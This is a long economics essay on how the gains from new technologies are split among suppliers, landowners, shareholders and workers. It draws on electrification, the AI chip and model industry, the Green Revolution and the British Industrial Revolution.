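Fiszbein and colleagues explain the split with a model of markups. Cheaper power reduces the number of workers needed per unit of output, because firms use more power in place of labour, but it also supports employment by lowering prices and bringing in more orders. The second effect depends on how far the price falls and how strongly customers respond. The model assumes that customers become less sensitive to price as a firm sells more, which economists call Marshall's second law of demand. A large firm therefore gains little by cutting its price and prefers to widen its markup.

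Suppose cheap power cuts every firm's costs by 5% and the number of workers needed for a given output by 6%. A small firm with a demand elasticity of 5 cuts its price by 4%, sells about 20% more and ends up with about 13% more workers. A large firm with an elasticity of 2 cuts its price by 2%, sells about 4% more and ends up with about 2% fewer workers. The large firm's markup rises from 2 to about 2.06, and its buyers get a smaller part of the saving than the small firm's do.

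The employment figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. The census recorded the value of output but not the quantity, so Fiszbein and colleagues could not observe prices or markups in their main data and used firm size as a stand-in. They report that larger firm size went with higher markups in an older sample that has quantities. But large firms may also have differed in how they could use electricity. Large firms cut their share of mid-skilled jobs, as one would expect if they were better at replacing craftsmen, and that would hold down employment even if markups did not change. A county's average firm size is also a poor guide to competition when its factories sell to the whole country.

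The missing prices also make the productivity result hard to interpret. If a large firm raises its markup, its value added per worker rises even when each worker makes no more than before, so part of the measured gain in those industries could come from higher markups. That would support the theory. In a second test, Fiszbein and colleagues split the sample by how large a market each industry could reach from its county, reasoning that firms with a wide market can grow large and gain market power. Employment again grew only in the group they expected to be more competitive, but this time measured productivity also grew more in that group, the reverse of the first result.

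The difference in employment is clear in 1900 and 1930, weaker in 1920, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in 1910 and 1940. It is still reasonable to conclude that electrification created more jobs in small-firm industries. Markups are a plausible but unproven reason.

### Chips, clouds, models and applications

AI now has several layers of suppliers. Chip designers sell to cloud companies, which rent computing to the developers who train and run models, and other firms build applications on those models. The conditions that protect a supplier differ greatly between layers.

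Profits are highest in chips. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in late October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Net income was $65.3 billion and the gross margin was 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so Nvidia charged about four times what its products cost to make, not counting research. Its chips are hard to copy, its customers have written their software around them, and the few factories that can make such chips are at full capacity.

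Nvidia's biggest customers have good reason to look for alternatives to its chips. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion of sales to the largest cloud companies, more than half the total. Two of those companies, Google and Amazon, already design their own AI chips. Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 71 to 72% for the following quarter, a small decline from a very high level, but one quarter's forecast can't show whether imitation has begun to reduce its margins.

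In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60% of the world market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Amazon's cloud division kept about 37% of its sales as operating profit in 2024, though most of that business was ordinary computing. The three companies supply AI developers, sell their products, invest in them and compete with them. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half the revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, comes through marketplaces run by these three companies. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to buy computing from all three over seven to ten years: about $114.5 billion from Google, at least $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft. By then, Amazon had invested at least $13 billion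 in Anthropic, and Google had committed up to $40 billion.

The developers have grown very fast but made very little profit. Almazora gives Anthropic's revenue and operating losses up to mid-2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives later quarterly results. The first-quarter loss is the half-year result minus the second-quarter result.

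| Period | Anthropic's revenue, $ billion | Operating profit or loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.6 | +0.97 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | −0.57 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares, so the operating figures are a better guide to the business. Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter, when it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing, several times the size of the loss. When demand for its models jumped, the owners of scarce computing received much of the extra money.

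OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also lost money in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts that show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Both developers therefore kept none of the gain from their models that year, and investors covered their losses.

Imitation is part of the reason they can't charge more. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks as of December 3. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If an innovator's profit shrinks at Nordhaus's rate of 20% a year, half of it is left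 after about three and a half years. A developer whose advantage lasts a few months has to earn back the cost of a model far more quickly, and then train the next one. This resembles the treadmill Cochrane described for farmers.

The lag overstates the pressure in some ways. Many customers will pay for the best model even if the second best costs much less, and a company that has built its work around one supplier may not want to switch. Anyone who runs a free, open-weight model also needs chips, so these models take business from closed developers but not from Nvidia.

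Applications are the easiest layer to enter. A small firm can build a legal or medical assistant on a rented model and switch models if the price rises. Its rivals can do the same, and the model developers sell applications too. Most application firms are private and publish no accounts, so their margins are largely unknown. The theory suggests that lasting profits will go to firms that own something their competitors can't rent, such as a customer's records or a product that a whole profession already uses.

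Nvidia's profits are not enough to establish that suppliers are keeping far more of the gain from AI than Nordhaus's 2%. Its profit in a single quarter was two-thirds of the $97 billion that Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated for American users' consumer surplus in all of 2024. But their figure leaves out benefits to businesses and to other countries, and the chips sold in 2026 will run for years. Much of Nvidia's revenue also comes from investors, by way of developers and cloud companies. That money pays for gains that people expect from AI, and Nvidia keeps it even if they don't arrive.

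### What Anthropic's share price implies

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Investors who pay that much for an unprofitable company expect very large profits later.

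PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion, set by private investors, made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50%. It estimated that the margin was already about 44% in the second quarter of 2026, so revenue is the harder target. If the required revenue grows in proportion to the valuation, a valuation of $1.75 trillion requires about $625 billion to $815 billion. That is nine to twelve times Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026. Buyers of the shares were betting that open-weight models and rival developers would not push prices down to cost.

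Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation doesn't show that they expected it to keep a large share of the social gain, because that share also depends on the size of the gain. Suppose AI eventually adds $10 trillion a year to the world's income, a little under a tenth of it. Discounted at 5%, this is worth $200 trillion, and Anthropic's valuation is less than 1% of that. If AI adds only $1 trillion a year, the same valuation is almost 9% of the gain. Other suppliers' profits would add to the share that suppliers keep.

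Share prices also include profit that one firm takes from another. If Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI with a product that is no better, Anthropic's value goes up and society gains nothing. Part of any valuation is just the return of money that investors put in, which PitchBook puts at $126.8 billion for Anthropic. Nordhaus's measure would leave out the normal return on that money.

Investors can also misjudge how much of the gain a company will keep. NBER suggests that part of the dot-com bubble may have come from investors in the 1990s overestimating how much of the gain from the internet its companies could keep. The internet turned out to be enormously useful, but much of the benefit went to its users. Anthropic's first weeks on the market show how unsure buyers are. The shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune,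 December 2026). By December 4 they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

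## Owners of land and other scarce assets

When a new technology depends on something that nobody can quickly produce more of, the owner of that thing can charge more for it. Farmers could copy Green Revolution seeds and buy more fertilizer, but they couldn't make more good rice land.

Suppose a hectare yields 2 tonnes of rice with the old seed and 3 tonnes with a high-yielding variety. All payments in the table are in tonnes of rice.

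| | Old seed | New seed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.0 | 3.0 | +50% |
| Labour | 1.0 | 1.1 | +10% |
| Fertilizer and other purchased inputs | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Rent | 1.0 | 1.5 | +50% |

Workers earn 10% more in total, while their share of the output falls from 50% to 37%. The split depends on who has to compete. If landless people in every village are looking for work, a farmer can hire extra labour at the old daily wage, so the additional 10% only pays for more days of work. Farmers who want to rent the hectare have to outbid each other. After paying for labour and inputs, a farmer has 1.5 tonnes left, and anyone who offers 1.3 in rent will lose the land to someone who offers 1.4.

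If land were plentiful and workers scarce, the same seed would instead leave rent at 1 tonne and raise workers' pay to 1.6 tonnes, about 45% more for each day's work. A family that owns its hectare and does all the work gains either way, because its income rises from 2 tonnes to 2.6.

Labour's share falls less if input costs are subtracted from output first. Workers then receive 42% of the remaining 2.6 tonnes. *Income Distribution Effects of Green Revolution in India* (Prahladachar, 1982) complains that critics of the seeds often failed to say which of the two shares they meant.

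Prahladachar's review of Indian field studies shows that real farms resembled the example. In 12 of 17 cases collected by the economist John Mellor, hired workers received between 5 and 15% of the extra output, compared with 10% in the example. In the North Arcot district of south India, farmers paid about 33% more in wages on each hectare of the new rice, and their own net income from it was nearly 76% higher. A typical farming household that switched gained 928 rupees a year. A typical landless household gained 276, but this raised its income by a third, from 836 rupees.

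Capital was sometimes scarce as well as land. In Ferozpur, in the Punjab, the shares going to labour and to land rent both fell when farmers switched seeds, while the combined share of rent, interest and profit rose. Much of the gain there went to people who had both land and money for fertilizer and equipment.

### The critics of the 1970s and the replies

In the early 1970s several economists, among them Keith Griffin, argued that the new seeds were making the rural poor poorer. They expected large farmers to adopt the seeds first, because those farmers had the cash and credit for fertilizer and pumps. Large farmers would use their profits to buy out struggling neighbours, and would evict tenants to farm the land themselves. Tractors would then pay for themselves on the bigger farms, so labourers would lose work too. Hazell and Ramasamy (1991) add in *The Green Revolution Reconsidered*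 that the critics expected small farmers to suffer from lower crop prices and more expensive inputs.

*Growth and Entitlements* (Osmani 1993) separates two claims that this argument combines. Inequality rises if large farmers gain more than small ones, but small farmers become poorer only if something also takes away their land or income.

Early evidence supported the critics about who adopted first. Indian surveys from 1967 to 1970, which Prahladachar reviews, found that larger farmers were more likely to grow the new varieties of all five crops studied. But the gap soon narrowed. A survey of 25,000 farmers in 1975–76 found no clear relationship between farm size and the area planted with new rice varieties in 14 of 17 states. *The Green Revolution* (Hayami and Ruttan, 1984) reports similar results for wheat in three districts of Pakistan as early as 1969–70. Farms of less than 12.5 acres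 had sown 73% of their wheat land with the new varieties, and farms of more than 50 acres had sown 79%.

Osmani thinks small farmers lost their fear of the seeds after watching their neighbours' harvests, and that public credit and subsidies then made adoption affordable. Prahladachar is more cautious. In North Arcot, farmers with a pump were much more likely to adopt the seeds, and few small farmers could afford one.

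Osmani also doubts that richer farmers bought up the land of poorer ones. In South Asia, most people who sold land did so in an emergency, to raise a particular sum. A family that needs 10,000 rupees for medical treatment has to sell two acres when land costs 5,000 an acre, but only one when it costs 10,000. So if the new seeds raise land prices, families in trouble sell less land. Records from 14 villages in the Indian Punjab fit this reasoning. Land sales grew by 7.9% a year before 1966/67 and fell by 1.1% a year afterwards, while prices rose faster. Osmani warns that the Punjab may be unusual, because its population growth also slowed. Higher prices also make it harder for landless families to buy land.

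A landlord can profit from better seed without evicting tenants, by raising the rent. Osmani argues that the new varieties could make tenants more attractive than hired workers, because the plants need careful weeding and well-timed fertilizer, and a tenant who keeps part of the crop needs less supervision. In Bangladesh, 35% of farmers who grew the new rice in its main season rented land, compared with 16% of those who grew traditional rice. Tractors weaken this argument because they make hired labour easier to supervise. In the Punjab and Haryana, where tractors were common, landlords did evict many tenants, but mostly before the seeds arrived. Tenants who stayed did not necessarily become much better off. At a rent of 1.5 tonnes, the tenant in the hectare example keeps only the 1.1 tonnes that pay for the labour.

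Hayami and Ruttan found little evidence that the seeds had led farmers to buy tractors. Large farmers in the Asian villages they studied had begun buying them earlier, and cheap official loans and overvalued currencies had made them artificially cheap. In the Philippine province of Laguna, the share of farms using tractors rose from 26% to 90% between 1966 and 1975. Labour per hectare of rice still rose from 88 to 106 days, because extra weeding and crop care added more days of work than tractors removed from ploughing.

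Their main reply to the critics is that more workers on the same land push wages down and rents up even if nobody changes seed. The farm labour force in South and Southeast Asia was growing by 1 to 2.5% a year, and farmland by about 1% at most. Suppose the number of labourers grows by 20% while the hectare in the example switches to the new variety, and total pay with the old seed would have stayed at 1 tonne. Each labourer now earns 8% less than before, but would have earned 17% less without the new seed. Someone who compared the village before and after would blame the seed for the fall in pay, even though the seed had made the fall half as large.

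Hayami and Ruttan support this with evidence that real wages later rose in the Punjab and other parts of north India where the new varieties had spread widely, and stagnated or fell where few farmers grew them. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the Punjab also had better irrigation and, as Osmani notes, slower population growth. The critics had a stronger case about inequality. Osmani judges that the evidence on farmers' relative incomes is mixed but leans slightly towards a widening gap.

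### North Arcot and Muda

Hazell and Ramasamy's study of North Arcot is one of the few that followed the same villages for long enough to test these arguments. The average farm there was only 1.2 hectares, and about a third of rural households were landless labourers. A team from Cambridge and Madras universities had surveyed 11 villages in 1973/74, when high-yielding varieties covered about 13% of the rice area. Hazell and Ramasamy's team resurveyed the villages in 1982/83, when those varieties covered more than 90%.

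A severe drought spoiled the comparison, so the team returned again in 1983/84. It had money to revisit only five villages and chose those the drought had hit hardest, which also had the least reliable water. Average family incomes there, in rupees at 1973/74 prices, were as follows:

| Household | 1973/74 | 1982/83 | 1983/84 | Change over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice farms of 1 hectare or less | 1,199 | 1,605 | 2,286 | +90% |
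| Larger rice farms | 2,764 | 2,809 | 3,268 | +18% |
| Farms without rice | 1,732 | 845 | 2,032 | +17% |
| Landless labourers | 935 | 912 | 2,102 | +125% |
| Households outside farming | 1,187 | 792 | 1,837 | +55% |

These figures are almost the opposite of what the critics predicted. Landless families gained the most in rupees as well as in percentage terms, and their average income came close to that of small farmers.

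The seeds can't explain all of this, however, because the ten-year comparison runs from a dry year to a wet one. Rainfall was about 35% below average in 1973/74 and 15% above it in 1983/84. Landless families earned slightly less in 1982/83 than in 1973/74, although the new varieties had become dominant by then. Their income more than doubled the next year, when the rain returned.

The samples were also tiny, with only 15 small and 5 large rice farms in these villages in the first survey. The large farms in the final sample were 63% bigger on average than those five, so their 18% rise in income is weak evidence of how any given farm fared. The large farms' net income per hectare fell by about a quarter. On the other hand, the surveys miss some of the earlier gains from better seed, because many farmers were already growing improved local rice in 1973/74.

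To correct for the weather, Hazell and Ramasamy modelled the regional economy with and without the growth in farm output, assuming normal rain. In the model, the growth raised the incomes of farmers and landless labourers by about 30%, and those of households outside agriculture by about 20%. Small farmers gained at least as much in proportion as large ones. The model depends on assumptions about how the local economy worked, but 30% is much more believable than 125%, and it still easily passes the absolute test. Labourers and farmers kept roughly the same relative positions, while households outside farming fell behind.

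Unlike the owners in the hectare example, these owners did not take nearly everything, partly because labour had become a little scarcer. Real wages rose by about 20% for men and about 10% for women, even though the average farm used 25% less hired labour. Hazell and Ramasamy found that members of large-farm families had largely stopped working for other farmers, which left more of the paid work to the landless. Local dairying and jobs outside farming were also growing, and some workers had moved away. Higher wage and fertilizer bills and a 13% fall in the price of rice then cut into the profits of large farms.

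An earlier study, *Project evaluation in regional perspective* (Bell, Hazell and Slade, 1982), covers the Muda River area of Malaysia, where an irrigation scheme let farmers grow two rice crops a year. Its results for 1967 to 1974, as cited by Hazell and Ramasamy, show that real income per person rose by 70% on average and by 97% among landless rice workers, even though tractors took over the ploughing. Farming households with land did even better. A second harvest creates far more work than a larger single harvest, so Muda is a favourable case for labourers. The figures also end a few years before combine harvesters took over much of the reaping.

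### Landlord districts and land reform

Landlords' power varied greatly across India. Under British rule, officials in some districts made a landlord, or zamindar, responsible for the land tax and recognized him as the owner. Elsewhere they collected the tax from individual cultivators or from village bodies. The landlord system formally ended in most of India in 1950, according to The Breakthrough Institute, and laws limiting the size of holdings followed.

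Dasgupta (2021), in *Weapons of the Weak*, compared the spread of high-yielding crop varieties across Indian districts with crime records and found that the new seeds contributed to a wave of banditry. A later version, *Technological Change, Inequality, and Social Unrest*, finds the effect mainly in districts with a history of landlord tenure. Dasgupta suggests that less of the productivity gain reached wages in those districts. This is plausible where a few families employ most of a village, but it is an interpretation of the crime figures rather than a measurement of wages. Banditry could also have risen even if wages had kept pace, because richer landowners are more profitable to rob.

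The old tenure systems still affect how land is distributed. Bharti, Blakeslee and Malik (2026), in *Land Inequality in India*, used ownership records for 270,000 villages, in which 46% of households have no land. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0, when every household owns the same amount, to 100, when one household owns everything. The average village scores 71. Villages just inside a former landlord area score 3 to 4 points higher than villages just across the border. Since neighbouring villages have much the same soil and climate, the old tenure systems are the likely cause of the difference.

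Bharti and colleagues also found that productive land is more unequally owned. Where the soil and climate are better for farming, holdings of more than 10 hectares take up a larger share of the land and more families own none. The Gini coefficient for land is about 1 point higher inside irrigation schemes. This seems to conflict with Osmani's argument that higher yields protect small owners from having to sell. Both could be right, since Osmani's evidence covers land sales over a few decades, while the village records reflect centuries of changes in ownership. The records also cover only one point in time, so they can't show when poorer families lost their land.

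The Green Revolution took decades to change how productivity varied with farm size in India. Chandio and Bevis (2026), in *Did the Indian Green Revolution Change the Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?*, followed more than 5,000 farm households between 1971 and 1999. At first, smaller farms produced more per acre. By 1999 the largest farms had closed much of the gap, and farms of around two hectares did worst, according to the economist Batabyal's summary, *Did the Green Revolution Help Some Farmers More Than Others?* (2025). Large farms had hired more workers and bought more machinery, especially in districts where the new varieties had spread furthest.

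This qualifies the claim that the new technology suited farms of every size. Seed works as well on half a hectare as on fifty, but a tractor is less useful on a small farm. Chandio and Bevis also found that the smallest farms may have become less likely to grow into medium-sized ones. Most of this was not yet visible when Hayami and Ruttan wrote in 1984.

If gains go to landowners, one way to share them is to spread land ownership before the gains arrive. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan redistributed farmland after the Second World War, and Bharti and colleagues attribute East Asia's relatively equal landholding mainly to such reforms. In their review, other countries had less success. Egypt's 1952 reform mostly helped the middle classes, and Brazil's in the 1990s did not noticeably reduce landlessness. The Philippines capped farm size in 1988, which made ownership more equal but lowered productivity.

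In India, changing the terms of tenancy reduced rural poverty more than redistributing land did. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared Indian states between 1958 and 1992, and found in *Land Reform, Poverty Reduction, and Growth* (2000) that rural poverty fell more where governments had passed more reform laws. Most of the effect came from tenants' rights and the abolition of middlemen. Landless workers benefited too, because farm wages rose. However, Osmani blames tenancy laws for many evictions, because landlords took back their fields before tenants could claim rights to them.

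### What plays the part of land for AI

An AI developer needs chips, buildings to house them, electricity and data. All of these can be scarce, but not in quite the same way as land. Farmland lasts indefinitely and its supply is nearly fixed, whereas chips are out of date within several years and manufacturers can build factories to make more.

High rents on computing therefore tend to attract new supply. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $8 an hour at the height of the shortage in 2023, but usually $2 to $3 by 2025. Demand exceeded supply again in 2026, when Anthropic had to spend heavily on short-term computing. Owners of computing capacity can earn very large rents for a year or two, but those rents can last only if demand keeps growing faster than factories can increase supply.

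Electricity supply is slower to expand. A new power station or transmission line can take many years to build, so data centres bid for plants that already exist. PJM, the organization that runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern American states, pays plant owners to have generating capacity available. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year from mid-2024, $270 the next year and $329 the year after. At those prices, an owner with 500 megawatts of eligible capacity would have earned about $5 million in the first year and $60 million in the third, without generating any more power. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9 billion of the second year's cost to demand from data centres.

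This is close to the hectare example, and households that buy electricity pay part of the rent. The lowest price was probably too low to keep every plant open, so some of the increase covers real costs. High prices should also lead companies to build new plants, unless planning rules or a shortage of turbines delays them.

Owners of data have done less well so far. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. That is less than 1% of what the company has promised to pay cloud companies for computing. The settlement isn't a market price for data, because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which left only the piracy claims. A writer whose book is one of millions has little bargaining power, because a developer can leave the book out with little effect on its model. The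 owner of a large and unusual collection, such as a hospital group's records, is in a stronger position.

### Who owns the companies

Most of these assets belong to companies, so the gains go to shareholders. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of household-held shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's distributional accounts. The richest 1% own about half and the poorer half own about 1%, a less even distribution than that of land in the average Indian village.

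Those figures leave out shares held in workplace pensions, which reach more people. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58% of American families owned some shares, either directly or through retirement accounts and funds. People who save in an index fund, which buys shares in every large listed company, own a stake in Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon without having to choose them.

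But most family shareholdings are small. Among families with any shares, the median holding was about $52,000. If AI raised all share prices by 50%, a family with that holding would gain $26,000, which is useful but less than a year's pay for most full-time workers. A family with $5 million in shares would gain $2.5 million, and the 42% of families without shares would gain nothing. Pension funds give many people a stake in shares, but the value of those stakes is spread much less evenly.

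The fastest growth has also been at companies in which ordinary savers could not invest directly. Anthropic was private until November 2026, when it sold only about 5% of the business to the public. Founders, employees and earlier investors held most of the rest, though index-fund savers owned part of it indirectly through Amazon and Google. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left a non-profit foundation with about 26% of the company, Microsoft with about 27%, and employees and other investors with the remainder. How widely the foundation's gains are shared will depend on how it spends the money.

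Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated that foreign investors owned about 40% of American company shares in 2019, and retirement plans about 30%. Foreign ownership spreads the gains across borders, but mainly to other rich countries and to state investment funds, and few of the world's poor own any shares.

### If capital could do all the work

Workers have usually gained when capital piled up, because machines needed people to run them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can take the place of labour. When capital per worker grows by a factor g, and firms pay both capital and labour what they add to output, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share changes by a factor of

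g^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Suppose labour starts with 60% of income and capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5, labour's share rises to 75%, because workers have become the scarce input. If σ is 2, labour's share falls to about 51%.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, considers the extreme case of an economy in which AI and robots can do every job. It argues that Thomas Piketty, the French economist who predicted ever-growing inequality of wealth, was probably wrong about the past but may be right about the future. In the past, each extra machine made labour scarcer and so raised wages, which limited capital's share of income. In a fully automated economy, owners could reinvest their profits in more machines and produce more without needing more workers, so that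 limit would disappear and labour's share would shrink towards zero. The rich would pull further ahead because they save more of their income and can find better investments.

A collapse in labour's share of income would not by itself make workers poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. Machines that can do the same work then multiply until output reaches 1,000. If each hour of human work still adds as much to output as before, workers still receive 60. Their share has fallen from 60% to 6%, but their pay buys as much as it did before.

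Scarce land or energy would change that result. Machines that can completely replace people are, in effect, extra workers. If they need the same land and power as everyone else, they push wages down and rents up, as population growth does in Hayami and Ruttan's account of Asian farming. Owners of land and power stations would then gain at the expense of people who live on wages.

Critics doubt that machines will ever replace human labour completely. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that labour can keep a large share of income even when machines do almost everything, provided the few remaining human tasks are essential and hard to replace. As everything else gets cheaper, spending shifts towards those tasks. Some may remain because customers want a person to do them, as with live music or childcare.

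Statistical estimates also favour the critics. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert et al., 2022) combined the results of 121 studies and put σ at about 0.3 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates. At that value, more capital raises labour's share. But the estimates are for machines that needed people to operate them, such as looms, lorries and computers. We can't use them to determine σ for a machine that also does the operator's job, which is the case Trammell and Patel have in mind.

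In *Dos Capital* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead questions whether today's property rights would survive if AI could do everything better than people. If they did not, present shareholdings would be a poor guide to who ends up rich. Trammell and Patel's argument assumes that AI can substitute completely for human labor and that ownership remains secure. A smaller shift of income to shareholders would require only weaker versions of these assumptions. If 10% of American national income moved from wages to the shareholders of American companies, and ownership stayed as it is, foreign investors would receive about 40% of that income and the richest tenth of Americans would receive most of the rest.

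## Wages and output in the British Industrial Revolution

Writers who fear that AI will enrich owners long before it helps workers often point to early industrial Britain. Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. The rate of profit on capital doubled, from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Workers did much better between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

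The 12% is a rise in the consumption wage, which is the wage adjusted for the prices of what workers bought. If those prices had moved in line with the price of output, the wage identity implies that labour's share would have fallen by 23% (1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 0.77), for example from 60% to 46%. Allen's estimates show a smaller fall, from about 60% to around half.

### Why profits might rise first

Allen's explanation is that Britain ran short of capital. In his model, a better technique has the same effect as extra workers, each of whom needs tools, a house and a share of a town's streets and drains. Employers couldn't easily make do with less capital per job, so he puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2.

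When the elasticity is this low, a small shortage of capital makes its owners much richer. Suppose new techniques raise the effective workforce by 10% while the capital stock stays the same. The formula given earlier for capital and labour shares implies that the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises by a factor of 1.1⁴, or 1.46. If capital started with 25% of income, it would end with 33%, leaving land aside.

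The higher profits then pay for the missing capital. On average, workers saved nothing, while landlords saved about 14% of their rents and capitalists about 20% of their profits, so if a fifth of national income moves from wages to profits, saving rises by about 4% of national income. Investment did rise, from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By mid-century the capital stock was growing as fast as the effective workforce, and from then on higher productivity raised wages as well as profits.

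Allen tested the explanation by changing one thing in the model at a time. When productivity grew only at its pre-industrial rate, neither output per worker nor inequality rose. When the population stayed constant, wages kept up with output almost throughout, because less saving was needed to equip new workers. But population growth can't be the whole explanation, because it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly.

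Allen's model reproduces the timing of the turn to higher wages, though he did not build that timing into it. He set its parameters so that labour's share fell by ten percentage points between 1770 and 1860, and the low elasticity follows from that fall. The model's explanation therefore depends on labour's share having actually fallen.

### Dear food and cheap cloth

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020; journal version 2022) concludes that labour's share of income changed little. Crafts kept Allen's wage data but used newer annual estimates of British output and output prices. The second column below comes from his index numbers.

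| Change, 1780 to 1840 | Allen's headline figures | Crafts's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +46% | +38% |
| Consumption wage | +12% | +21% |
| Price of output relative to workers' purchases | 0% (assumed) | −16% |
| Labour's share implied by the identity | −23% | +4% |

Two of the differences are corrections. Crafts found that Allen's method, carried out correctly, gives 39% for output per worker, close to the 38% in the newer data. The 12% for wages comes from an older index by the historian Charles Feinstein. Using Allen's revised cost of living instead gives 18%, or the 21% in the table with five-year averages.

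The price term matters more. British mills were producing cheaper and cheaper cloth, while workers spent much of their pay on food. The product wage, which measures pay against the price of output, rose by 44%, slightly more than output per worker. Workers therefore received as large a share of the value of output as before, although their pay didn't buy much more food. Even with Allen's figures of 46% growth in output per worker and 12% growth in real wages, a 16% fall in the relative price of output would reduce the implied drop in labour's share from 23% to about 8%.

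Foreign customers got much of the benefit of Lancashire's machines, as the world's rice buyers later did from the Green Revolution. Britain exported a great deal of cloth, and between 1801 and 1840 the quantity of imports that a given quantity of exports could buy fell by 44%.

Profits still grew much faster than wages in Crafts's figures. Capital's share of income rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, while land's share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Labour's share barely changed, going from about 61% to 60%. Crafts describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich.

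Allen had anticipated part of this objection by also calculating labour's share in each year's prices, which removes any distortion from relative prices. The share still fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. Allen and Crafts therefore disagree about the size of national income in money terms as well as about food prices. Allen's later estimates favour Crafts on this point. They are based on social tables, which are contemporary lists of social classes and their incomes, and they put labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

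Crafts's figures aren't precise enough to rule out a small fall in labour's share. His estimate goes from 59% in 1840 to 65% in 1850 and back to 60% in 1860, which looks more like measurement error than a real change. The result also depends on the starting date, because labour's share fell from 61% in 1770 to 56% in 1800. Crafts therefore thinks the name "Engels' pause", if it applies to labour's share at all, fits the late eighteenth century better than the early nineteenth.

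The gains to be shared were also smaller than the famous inventions suggest. Output per worker grew by slightly less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830. In cotton spinning it rose a hundredfold, but textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of British workers even in 1851. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after James Watt's patent.

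### Population and war

Britain's population grew by 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year over the next half-century. More people had to live off much the same farmland, which made food more expensive. In earlier centuries, population growth above about 0.5% a year had pushed real wages down. Crafts calculates that by 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than the old economy could have supported without wages falling. Each extra 1% of population had previously lowered wages by about 0.7%, so wages should have fallen by about 25%, but they rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820.

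On this view, industrialization did much more for workers than comparing wages before and after suggests. Hayami and Ruttan made the same argument about new rice varieties in Asian villages. The 25% figure depends on an old relationship continuing to hold in a changing economy, so it is rough, but the direction is hard to dispute.

Bad harvests and the long war with France also made grain expensive at the start of the nineteenth century. The Corn Laws, which restricted imports of foreign grain, then kept bread prices high until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Allen mentions these events but thinks they may have been incidental, because his model reproduces the stagnation in wages without them. It also reproduces most of the later rise without the cheap American grain that arrived after 1870.

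This is weak evidence that war and the Corn Laws didn't matter. They would have hurt workers by making food more expensive relative to cloth, which can't happen in Allen's model because it contains only one good. Crafts's figures include this effect but don't show how much of the 16% came from each of war, tariffs and population growth.

### Other ways of counting wages

The economic historian Gregory Clark is much more optimistic about wages. He estimates that real earnings rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker in Allen's figures and much more than in Crafts's. He also estimates that output per person grew by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73% in the estimates Allen uses. If both of Clark's estimates are right, workers were the main winners.

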